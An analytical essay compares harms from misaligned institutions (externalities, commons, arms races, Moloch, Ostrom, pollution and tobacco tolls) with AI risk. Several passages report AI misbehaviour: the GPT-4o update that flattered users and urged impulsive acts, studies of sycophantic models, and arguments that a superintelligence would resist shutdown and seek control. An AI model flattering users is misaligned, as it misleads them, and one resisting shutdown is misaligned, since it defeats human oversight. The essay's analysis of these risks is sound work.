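# Are economic incentives and misaligned institutions a larger risk to humanity than artificial intelligence?

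## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many writers on artificial intelligence argue that the danger people fear from it already exists in markets, companies and states whose rules reward harmful results. Others reply that advanced AI is a separate hazard and could do far more damage than any of these. An *institution* here is a lasting arrangement of rules and incentives that shapes what people do, such as a market, a company, a law or a state. A *misaligned institution* is one whose rules reward results that the people it affects would reject, such as a coal market in which nobody pays for the smoke. The smoke is an *externality*, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose the action and is not included in its price. *AI alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. The gravest fears are about alignment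 failing in a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The answer matters for how governments and donors spend their money and for what the public worries about. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the data scientist Sanders and the security technologist Schneier think the usual proposals address the wrong problem. They reject a pause in AI research, moratoria on data centres and government screening of the most advanced models. They call instead for strong antitrust enforcement, taxes on AI profits, charges for energy and environmental costs, and company directors who answer to more than their majority shareholders. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence would see little protection in these measures. Arguments about funding usually start with the size of a danger, but size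 alone does not settle them, since a large problem may also be hard to solve.

### Three versions of the claim, and the opposing view

The most dismissive version is the *distraction claim*, which is that institutions are the real danger and fear of AI draws attention away from them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls belief in an existential threat from AI an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism (the business of collecting and exploiting data about people's behaviour) and from the concentration of computing power. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, and that these warnings turn immediate questions about corporate accountability, displaced workers and biased algorithms into abstract ones.

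This claim contains two assertions, either of which could be true without the other. One is that the threat from AI is not credible. *Humanity in the Age of AI* supports this by noting that from 2023 to 2025 there was no sustained self-improvement by AI systems, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment. AI changes quickly, so a record that ends in 2025 is soon out of date, and even an up-to-date one would show only that the hazard had not yet arrived. Nor do the motives of people who warn about AI determine whether they are right.

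The other assertion, that fear of AI crowds out concern for present harms, can be tested by experiment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at Zurich, ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, participants who had read dramatic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to current problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that puts the sample at 10,800 people, notes that Hoes was unsympathetic to what she calls "sci-fi doom", so any bias of hers would have run against the finding. However, the experiments measured opinion. Worry about AI could still divert regulators' staff hours and foundations' money from present harms, because those resources are finite in a way that concern is not.

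The *incentives claim* is that AI is dangerous because of the incentives under which companies build and use it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for foundational work on machine learning, gave an example in a September 2025 interview with the Financial Times. He predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would cause mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* to support their thesis that the real danger may be the economic system in which AI develops.

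Hinton himself does not go so far. He blames the economic system for job losses, but he mainly blames the technology for the risk of extinction. *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity, once superintelligence exists, at 10% to 20%. He told an audience in August 2025 that a superintelligent system would have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025). He also thinks a profit-driven race may be bringing that danger closer.

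The incentives claim also covers two different accounts of what goes wrong. In one, AI does exactly what its owners want. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy, without any malfunction or malicious user, merely by amplifying the concentration of capital. Maximilian Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* fits this account too. It holds that the fundamental conflicts over AI are among humans with divergent interests, not between humans and machines, a view Autor (2026) endorses in a review. In the other account, the AI is unsafe and competition gets it released anyway. *Why we can’t align AI until we align ourselves*, an essay contest entry, places the main danger in race dynamics, externalities and incentives that make the deployment of unsafe AI nearly certain. This second account depends on AI being dangerous in itself, because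 otherwise the pressure to release early would produce a bad product but no catastrophe.

A third position, the *common-cause claim*, is that the same competitive dynamics produce both the damage institutions do and the danger from AI. It relies on two terms. A *coordination failure* is an outcome that no one can escape by acting alone, even though another available outcome would be better for everyone. A *multipolar trap* is a coordination failure among competitors, in which those who sacrifice a shared value beat those who refuse to. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes the AI race as this kind of trap, in which every company and government publicly acknowledges the dangers, "and none can afford to stop".

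Such a trap can arise without capitalism. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Two states without capitalist economies could face the same pressure. The natural way out is an agreement, but *transaction costs* often prevent one. These are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing an agreement.

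The opposing view is that AI would be dangerous even under good institutions. Its proponents point out that developers have no reliable way to give a system the goals they intend. O'Neill and colleagues, who sympathize with the incentives claim, also describe this alignment problem as unsolved. Proponents then argue that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. If the system is far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to correct it. None of these steps depends on a profit motive. Sanders and Schneier praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers and licensed data, as proof that AI development can serve the public instead of investors. But if a similar consortium built a superintelligence, its engineers would still have to solve the alignment problem.

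A defender of the incentives claim can answer that good institutions would delay a system's release until engineers knew it was safe. The answer has force, but it assumes that every capable developer would wait and that tests could reveal an unsafe system before release. Better institutions could make developers wait, but whether the tests would work is a technical question, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

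### A rule for sorting harms

Hinton's remedies suggest a way to distinguish these claims. To prevent extinction, he wants engineers to give AI models something like a "maternal instinct" towards humans, which is a design change. He offers no design change for unemployment. More generally, we can ask whether changing the technology or changing the incentives would have prevented a given harm.

Sanders and Schneier imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor a great deal of time. The doctor could spend that time listening to patients and explaining things to them, or the managers of the practice could give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases. A better assistant would not save the four jobs, and might make the dismissals more tempting, but rewarding the managers differently could save them. The harm is therefore an incentive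 problem. Hinton uses the same multiple but expects the better result, because he thinks patients would gladly use five times as much health care. Since his reason is demand, the outcome on his account also depends on the market rather than the software.

Errors of fact, by contrast, are a technical problem. AI models still mix things up and can be fooled by simple tricks, even though developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this and, as Sanders and Schneier acknowledge, have made it a priority.

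The rule thus consists of two tests, which give four possible results:

| | A change of incentives would prevent the harm | A change of incentives would not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A change of technology would prevent it | Joint problem: either repair is enough | Technology problem |
| A change of technology would not prevent it | Incentive problem | Another cause, or two causes each sufficient alone |

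The rival claims differ on where the worst harms would fall. Supporters of the distraction claim expect nearly all the harms that matter to fall in the lower left cell, many of them with no AI involved. If the opposing view is right, the worst outcome is in the upper right cell, and no reform of markets or states would prevent it. The common-cause claim implies that escaping competitive pressure would prevent both kinds of harm.

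Both tests require care about what changes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who also classify risks by what would have prevented them, warn that changing one person's behaviour often doesn't change the level of risk, because someone else in the same position faces the same pressure. A change of incentives must therefore apply to all competitors.

Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but better vision would not have helped. Less pressure on the engineers probably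 would have, and a brake with fewer false alarms might have too, so anyone asking whether "a change to the technology" would have prevented the crash has to specify which change.

Some cases are hard to classify even when all the facts are known, and flattery by chatbots is one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. During training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour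 was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in a small trial liked it.

A different set of scores would probably have prevented the harm. Giving less weight to popularity in the release decision would probably have prevented it too, since the testers' doubts might then have prevailed. Further investigation would not settle whether the technology or the company's incentives were to blame, because a thumbs-up is both an engineering input and a measure of what customers want. Sanders and Schneier run into the same difficulty when they list flattery among the technological problems but attribute it to the developers' choice to train models that please users.

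The wider evidence also points both ways. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the flattering one were about 25% more convinced they were right, about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. A developer who removes the flattery therefore risks losing customers. Yet OpenAI began to withdraw its update three days after completing the release, even though test users had liked it, so companies can resist the commercial pressure. Cheng and colleagues call for both kinds of remedy: training that looks beyond users' immediate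 satisfaction, and audits that regulators would require before release.

Joint problems can be counted twice in a total of harms. Better technology and better incentives would each prevent the flattery, so adding together the harm that each would prevent counts the flattery twice.

### Three measures of harm

Harms must be measured as well as sorted to show which are larger, and there are three common measures. *Deaths per year* suits harms that are already under way, such as air pollution. *Expected deaths over a century* puts continuing harms and possible disasters on one scale. The *probability of existential catastrophe* covers only the very worst outcomes.

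That last measure depends on the difference between two kinds of risk. A *global catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. This loss could be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but it would not show up in a count of deaths.

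People who make the distraction claim often compare the millions of deaths a year they attribute to existing institutions with the probability of an AI disaster. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first is a yearly rate based on records and the second is a probability based on judgement about something that has never happened. The fact that AI has killed few people so far is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe from systems that do not yet exist.

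Expected deaths give a common unit. For a steady harm that kills *D* people a year, the total over a century is 100 × *D*. For a single disaster that has probability *p* of occurring within the century and would kill *N* people, the expected number is *p* × *N*. Take a purely illustrative harm that kills one million people a year, which makes 100 million over the century. A disaster that would kill all eight billion people now alive, with a probability of 1%, comes to 80 million. At 2% it comes to 160 million and the order reverses. The two are equal when

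*p* = 100 × *D* / *N*,

which in this example is 1.25%. The comparison can thus turn on a difference of one percentage point in a quantity that nobody can observe.

Published probabilities are rarely in the form this calculation needs. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as Ma words it, applies after superintelligence is developed, so one must first multiply it by the chance that superintelligence appears within the century. If that chance were one half, the range would fall to 5% to 10%, or 400 to 800 million expected deaths. The calculation for the steady harm assumes that the yearly toll will stay constant for a hundred years, which few tolls have done.

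Expected deaths also omit the later generations that extinction would prevent, because the formula counts only people who die. The probability of existential catastrophe accounts for that loss but gives no weight to smaller harms. A harm that killed a million people every year for ever would score zero unless it also made an existential catastrophe more likely. A condition that raises this probability without being the catastrophe itself is a *risk factor*, and the usual example is hostility between great powers. Measuring deaths per year favours the conclusion that institutions are the larger danger, because institutions have a long record and advanced AI has hardly any. Measuring the probability of existential catastrophe favours the opposite conclusion, because most institutional harm can count only as a risk factor. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about which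 danger is greater because they use different measures.

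## How individually sensible choices produce collective harm

Anyone who attributes deaths to institutions has to explain how institutions cause those deaths when few of the people in them mean any harm. Social scientists have described several mechanisms that often occur together but call for different remedies.

### Six mechanisms

Externalities are the most familiar example of individually sensible choices producing collective harm. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone who sells a house to an incompetent wasp farmer. Buyer and seller both gain, but the wasps sting the neighbours, who had no say in the sale. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a state could correct such cases with a tax equal to the harm to others, so that whoever chooses the activity bears its full cost.

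Boycotts seldom have the same effect. Alexander supposes that a company has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and that it earns an extra $10 million from a practice they all find appalling. A customer who leaves has to pay a rival $50 more, and costs the company $100. The practice becomes unprofitable only when more than 100,000 customers leave. A customer who expects fewer to leave would spend the extra $50 without ending the practice, and one who expects more to leave can stay and still see it end.

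A *commons* is a shared resource that each person's use depletes. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture shared by herders. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the income from it, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. Slate Star Codex gives the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery as a real example. Environmentalists' warnings of a collapse worried the fishermen, but anyone who caught less would only have left more fish for competitors.

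Arms races are usually modelled as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two hostile states each decide whether to arm. The scores below are illustrative and run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's score first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
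| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A scores 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore arms in either case. B reasons the same way, so each scores 2 when both could have scored 3 by holding back. Neither state is safer relative to the other, and both have spent money they could have used elsewhere.

*Information asymmetry* means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are faulty and worth $4,000, but only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. If owners of sound cars want at least $8,000, they withdraw, buyers realise that only faulty cars are left, and the price drops to $4,000. The sound cars go unsold,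 although buyers value them at more than their owners are asking.

In a *principal-agent problem*, one person acts for another but has interests of their own. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, mentions a tax system that makes it cheaper for companies to pay for medical care than for patients to pay for it themselves. The company then decides what to buy, even though the decision affects its employees' care.

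The last mechanism is *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Striking published results were once a fair sign of good science. But when journals and universities reward striking results, a scientist who adopts stricter statistics gets fewer of them and falls behind colleagues who don't. Similarly, users' thumbs-up ratings were a sign of usefulness until OpenAI trained GPT-4o to win them, which pushed the model towards flattery.

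### The polluted lake

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses a story from the FAQ that combines an externality, a commons and a prisoner's dilemma with many players. A thousand companies own identical fish farms on one lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms have no filter running, the monthly profit in dollars is

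1,000 − *k* for a farm without a filter, and 700 − *k* for a farm with one.

| Farms without a filter | Profit of each farm without one | Profit of each farm with one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 however many others have already done the same. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, which leaves the farms together $700 a month worse off. In the story, Steve is the first to switch off his filter, and his neighbours copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, he earns $600 a month, less than he made when everyone filtered.

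Steve then proposes a pact, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 a month while the signatories earn $699. They start to envy Mike, and the pact falls apart. It could have worked without him. By the formula, any 301 farmers who could bind themselves to filter would each earn $1 a month even if the other 699 polluted, compared with zero if nobody filtered. But the 699 would earn $301 each, so every farmer would rather be one of them.

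The farmers lack a way to enforce the pact. Alexander proposes that Steve declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who runs without a filter. A fine of more than $299 a month would be enough, while a tax on Pigou's principle would be $999, the harm that one unfiltered farm does to the rest. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries, and a bargain of the kind the economist Ronald Coase described would need the agreement of a thousand owners. In theory, there is also a technical remedy. If a filter cost less than $1 a month, each farmer would run one for his own benefit. Because both enforcement and a cheaper filter could solve the problem, it is a joint problem under the two tests for sorting harms.

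### The argument of "Meditations on Moloch"

Moloch is a Canaanite god whom the poet Allen Ginsberg used as an image of modern civilisation, and Alexander borrows the name for whatever keeps people in systems they all dislike. He lists fourteen cases that he treats as multipolar traps, including arms races, cancer, sweatshops and the lake. He argues that, in general, competitors who refuse to sacrifice a shared value eventually die out. Once all the survivors have sacrificed it, their relative positions are about the same as before and everyone is worse off.

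His clearest illustration is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. As the population grows and food runs short, rats who give up art to look for food survive slightly more often, until no artists remain. Similarly, a sweatshop owner might like to pay his workers more, but unless his rivals do the same, their lower prices will bankrupt him.

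Alexander then gives four reasons why the world is not much worse than it is. The first is surplus. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it live in plenty until others arrive and multiply, and he thinks humanity is now living through such a period. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who starved his slaves to save money would get less work out of them. The third is that many competitions reward people for satisfying others. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let its quality fall too far without losing its American customers, or its wages without losing its workers. The fourth is coordination, which in his account requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments, guilds, schools and groups of friends who shun cheats all provide both.

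He expects technology to weaken all but the last of these. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people can, the plantation no longer has to keep workers content. He therefore ends the essay hoping that a benevolent superintelligence will do the coordinating.

The coffee plantation also shows how the mechanisms described above can make it profitable to cause harm. If the owner finds a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill, and the customers don't know about it, information asymmetry lets him profit by harming them. If his fields destroy the habitat of a rare bird, the loss is an externality. Where these mechanisms are absent, the pursuit of profit can serve customers and workers fairly well. Alexander's examples show that gaps between profit and welfare exist, but not that they are large enough to make markets a grave danger.

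### Whether the traps are one thing

A critic can accept all fourteen cases and still reject the principle. In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) discusses the theory that the world's crises share structural roots, and says of the essay's examples, "There is no common dynamic". Wilberg distinguishes perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, and thinks some of the cases combine all three.

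*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* sets out the difficulty in more detail. Alexander's principle requires that those who refuse the sacrifice disappear, but in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma they merely score lower. The post proposes a model that does include disappearance. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and play the dilemma. Each one always cooperates or always defects, and those with higher scores leave more copies of themselves. If *x* is the share of cooperators, and *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> are the average scores of cooperators and defectors, then

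d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>).

With the scores from the arms-race table, *f*<sub>C</sub> is 1 + 2*x* and *f*<sub>D</sub> is 2 + 2*x*. Cooperators always score one point less than defectors, so their share falls towards zero from any starting share below 100%. The rats, the sweatshops and cancer fit this model well.

The lake example fits it only in part. A farmer who keeps his filter while a few neighbours pollute makes less money than they do, but he still makes a profit. He runs at a loss only when more than 700 farms pollute, and competition drives conscientious farmers out of business only after that point. An appeal to conscience might therefore work early on, while farmers can still afford to filter. Once filtering would bankrupt them, only an enforced rule that made it profitable would help.

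If different kinds of institutions share no common dynamic, evidence about one kind is of little use for judging another. Showing that fishing fleets tend to destroy fish stocks, for example, does not show that legislatures or armies tend towards ruin.

Richard Ngo's parody *Meditations on Mot* also challenges the idea of a single force, but on different grounds. It blames another Canaanite god, Mot, for uncured diseases and the lack of flying cars. Nobody thinks a force is holding back flying cars, because lacking a technology is the default. According to *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, Ngo holds that failures to coordinate are also the default, and that people overcome them by designing institutions, much as engineers overcome technical limits. On this view, a polluted lake is evidence of a missing institution, which people can often create.

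People may also cooperate without a king. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that true one-off dilemmas are rare, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to cooperate. Suppose that each state in the arms-race table will arm forever if the other arms once. A state that arms first gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so it will hold back if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The same reasoning could in theory protect the lake. If a single defection made every farmer abandon his filter permanently, the defector would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in each month after that. A farmer who valued next month's money at even 30% of this month's would keep his filter on. In practice, few farmers would believe that all the others would ruin themselves over a loss of $1 each.

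Nintil adds that real companies rarely face the perfect competition assumed in the sweatshop example. They merge, form cartels and offer different conditions to attract different workers. These practices limit the argument, though a cartel that protects its members from each other may do so at its customers' expense. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* defends Alexander by arguing that today's cooperation may depend on a temporary surplus, perhaps from fossil fuels. Nobody can test this defence until the surplus ends, and it turns a claim about present institutions into a forecast about the distant future.

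### Communities that govern a commons

Communities can punish overuse much more precisely than the collapse of a whole lake does, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying some that had worked out how. Until the 1980s many scholars followed Hardin and others in presuming that the users of a commons could not organise themselves, and recommended state control or private ownership. Ostrom studied forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had long managed successfully. They shared no single set of rules, but in 1990 she proposed eight *design principles* that they tended to have in common. The right-hand column applies these principles to the fish farmers.

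| Principle | On the lake |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Everyone knows who may farm there and which waters count |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A farm with twice the fish pays for twice the filtering |
| A say for users in changing the rules | The farmers vote on the filter standard |
| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | Inspectors hired by the farmers test the water at each farm |
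| Penalties that start small and grow | Steve gets a warning, then a fine, then a larger one |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local panel hears a farmer who says his filter broke |
| Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise | The government lets the farmers collect their own fines |
| For larger systems, local bodies nested within wider ones | The lake association belongs to a council for the whole river |

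Monitoring and small penalties address a weakness in Steve's pact. Each farmer can see that the others are complying, and a single offender does not make the arrangement collapse. SESMAD, a database on environmental governance hosted at Dartmouth College, treats the principles as separate theories, and a community can satisfy some of them without the others.

The evidence for Ostrom's design principles is fairly good. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 studies that had evaluated the principles and scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, with detailed case studies averaging 3.85 and nine purely theoretical papers averaging only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from theory rather than fieldwork. The review also coded 77 cases for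 whether each principle was present and whether management had succeeded. For every principle, the cases that fitted Ostrom's prediction outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. The association was weakest for nesting, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

These figures do not prove that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust each other may find it easy both to agree on rules and to look after a forest. Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers reported, and many of the case studies did not mention every principle. They also note that some communities with a long record of success have struggled with new developments, such as a market for their timber.

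The findings still refute the strong claim that a shared resource is doomed unless a state or a private owner takes it over. They apply best where users can identify each other, talk, and watch what others do. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and her colleagues found that isolated, anonymous people overused a shared resource, and that letting them talk reduced the overuse even though nothing they said was binding.

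Larger problems often lack these conditions. The atmosphere has billions of users, and no one can exclude any of them. Slate Star Codex describes climate conferences at which rich countries want poor ones to bear the cost and poor countries want the reverse. In an arms race, each side has reason to hide what it is doing, which makes monitoring hard. Any agreement between AI developers faces the same difficulty. Ostrom's work therefore gives more reason for optimism about forests and fisheries than about the global dangers that might rival AI as risks.

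### The same traps without capitalism

Planned economies have also produced these harms, although people who blame institutions for them often blame capitalism in particular. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported. The country had little use for much of the catch, but the state plan rewarded crews for the quantity they took. No shareholder profited, but the whales were a commons, and the plan's targets had stopped measuring anything that Soviet citizens needed.

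Democratic governments do no better when their own incentives are wrong. Alexander blames resistance to regulation for the loss of the northern cod, but Canada did set quotas. It set them too high, partly because its scientists had overestimated the stock, and closed the fishery in 1992. Elsewhere, he argues that even politicians who think prison terms are too long hesitate to shorten them because voters would blame them for any crime a released prisoner went on to commit.

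The King of the Lake would raise a principal-agent problem of his own. Without filters each farmer earns nothing, so a king who enforced filtering could take $699 a month from every farm, nearly all the gain, and still leave each farmer $1 better off. Alexander suggests that an absolute monarch stands outside every competition, but admits that one then risks getting Stalin. It is doubtful that a monarch even escapes competition, because he has to keep the support of generals and officials who could replace him.

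Competition, which some writers blame for these harms, is a better explanation because it covers arms races as well as sweatshops, but it doesn't explain every case. The Soviet fleets were trying to meet targets more than beat rivals, and an official can neglect the public without pressure from competitors. Competition can also protect people, as when a plantation has to bid for workers.

Capitalism still makes some traps worse. A company that refuses to cut costs at others' expense may lose investors as well as customers, and the owners who benefit from such cost-cutting have money to spend on resisting regulation. But ownership alone does not determine what happens to the lake. If a ministry owned all the farms and paid a thousand managers according to the profits of their own farms, the managers would switch off their filters just as the companies did. A single company that owned every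 farm would run all the filters, because it would bear the whole $700,000 loss. But neither the ministry nor the company would have a financial reason to worry about waste that flowed out of the lake to people downstream.

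## Counting the harm that markets and institutions already cause

Researchers have to estimate how many people these mechanisms kill, because death certificates record heart attacks and strokes and hardly ever the smoke behind them. The usual method compares the world as it is with an imagined one in which people's exposure is absent or very low. Suppose a share *p* of people is exposed to something that multiplies their death rate from a disease by *r*. The exposure then accounts for this share of all deaths from the disease:

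*p*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)).

If a quarter of adults smoke, and smokers die of a disease at five times the rate of other people, half of all deaths from that disease are attributable to smoking. Much of the disagreement about death tolls comes from uncertainty about the ratio between the two death rates. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, an edition of the recurring Global Burden of Disease study, covers 560 pairs of a risk and a disease.

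### Three large tolls

Air pollution killed 7.9 million people in 2023, about one in eight of all deaths, according to the Health Effects Institute (2025), an American research body. It attributes 4.9 million of these deaths to outdoor fine particles, 2.8 million to smoke inside homes and 470,000 to ozone. Household smoke comes largely from families who cook with wood or dung because they have nothing better, so it reflects poverty more than misdirected incentives. Pollution from fossil fuels is a much clearer case of an externality.

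Estimates of annual deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution differ nearly fourfold. The lowest comes from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health. Its 2026 edition puts the toll at 2.73 million deaths a year, according to Estado de Minas' *Aquecimento global põe a saúde sob pressão* (2026), while Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026. Schimbările climatice accelerează criza globală de sănătate* gives its figure as an average of 2.78 million a year since 2016. In *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels*, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) used satellite data and models to estimate that all outdoor air pollution causes 8.34 million deaths a year, with a 95% interval from 5.63 to 11.19 million. They attribute 5.13 million of these to fossil fuels, according to the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *Phasing out fossil fuels could save millions of lives*. *Defining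 and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) cites data that put the fossil-fuel toll above 10 million.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). UN News reported an earlier WHO figure of 8.7 million in *WHO hails Mauritius, Netherlands for tobacco control measures but global risks remain*. Such a large drop within a few years probably reflects revised estimates more than lives saved. *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system* gives both 7.7 million and, for 2021, a combined total of about 7.4 million deaths from smoking and second-hand smoke.

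Second-hand smoke is an externality, but most of the people tobacco kills chose to smoke, so it is less obvious that their deaths belong in a count of institutional harm. Two reasons to include them are that for decades cigarette makers knew more about the danger than their customers did, which is information asymmetry, and that nicotine is addictive. In the countries WHO has surveyed, over 60% of smokers on average intend to quit, so many of them are not getting what they want from the market. High taxes reduce smoking, yet only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's people, tax tobacco at the level WHO recommends. Private shareholders are not always the obstacle, since a state monopoly makes nearly all the cigarettes in China, which has more smokers than any other country.

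The death toll of antibiotic-resistant infection depends on what it is compared with. Using 520 million records, including hospital discharges, laboratory samples and insurance claims, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimate two tolls for 2021 in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. If every resistant infection had instead been treatable with drugs, 1.14 million fewer people would have died. If those infections had not occurred at all, 4.71 million fewer would have died. Only the first figure isolates the harm of resistance. Resistance is a commons problem because each course of antibiotics may help the patient who takes it but also favours the resistant bacteria that threaten everyone else.

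| Harm | Deaths a year | Range | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, all sources | 7.9 million | 5.6–11.2 million for outdoor air alone | Externality; poverty in the case of household smoke |
| Fossil-fuel air pollution (part of the row above) | 2.7–5.1 million | Over 10 million in some data | Externality |
| Tobacco | Over 7 million | Up to 8.7 million in older counts | Information asymmetry, addiction, externality |
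| Resistant infection | 1.14 million | 1.00–1.28 million | Commons |

### Why new antibiotics do not pay

A replacement for a failing antibiotic is worth a great deal to society but earns very little for the company that invents it. Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it too. The few patients who need it take it for a week or two, whereas a patient with high blood pressure may take pills for decades. Hospitals also compare its price with that of old antibiotics that cost a few dollars.

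Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and 20,000 patients a year need it at $2,000 a course. It would bring in $40 million a year. Even with no interest or manufacturing costs, it would take 25 years to recover the development cost, and the patent would expire before then. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic against resistant urinary infections in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

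One remedy is to pay drug companies for keeping antibiotics available instead of for how much they sell. In 2022, England's health service began paying a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, regardless of how many patients receive them, so the companies don't lose revenue when doctors hold the drugs in reserve.

But the broken market for new drugs explains only some of these deaths. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps many antibiotics out, would avert 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. They forecast that better treatment of severe infections and wider access to suitable antibiotics would avert 92 million. Many of those 92 million deaths would result from a shortage of ordinary health care, which a prize for developing new drugs would not fix.

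### The Lancet estimate for four industries

The most widely cited attempt to attribute deaths to commerce itself is by Gilmore and colleagues, whose paper opened a 2023 series in the medical journal The Lancet. They estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for 19 million deaths a year, or 34% of all deaths. They took the deaths that the Global Burden of Disease study for 2019 attributes to each risk and assigned them to the corresponding product. Harmful business practices add at least 1.2 million deaths, which brings the total to 20.3 million. They consider this an underestimate because it leaves out lead, prescribed opioids and the dumping of toxic waste, among other things.

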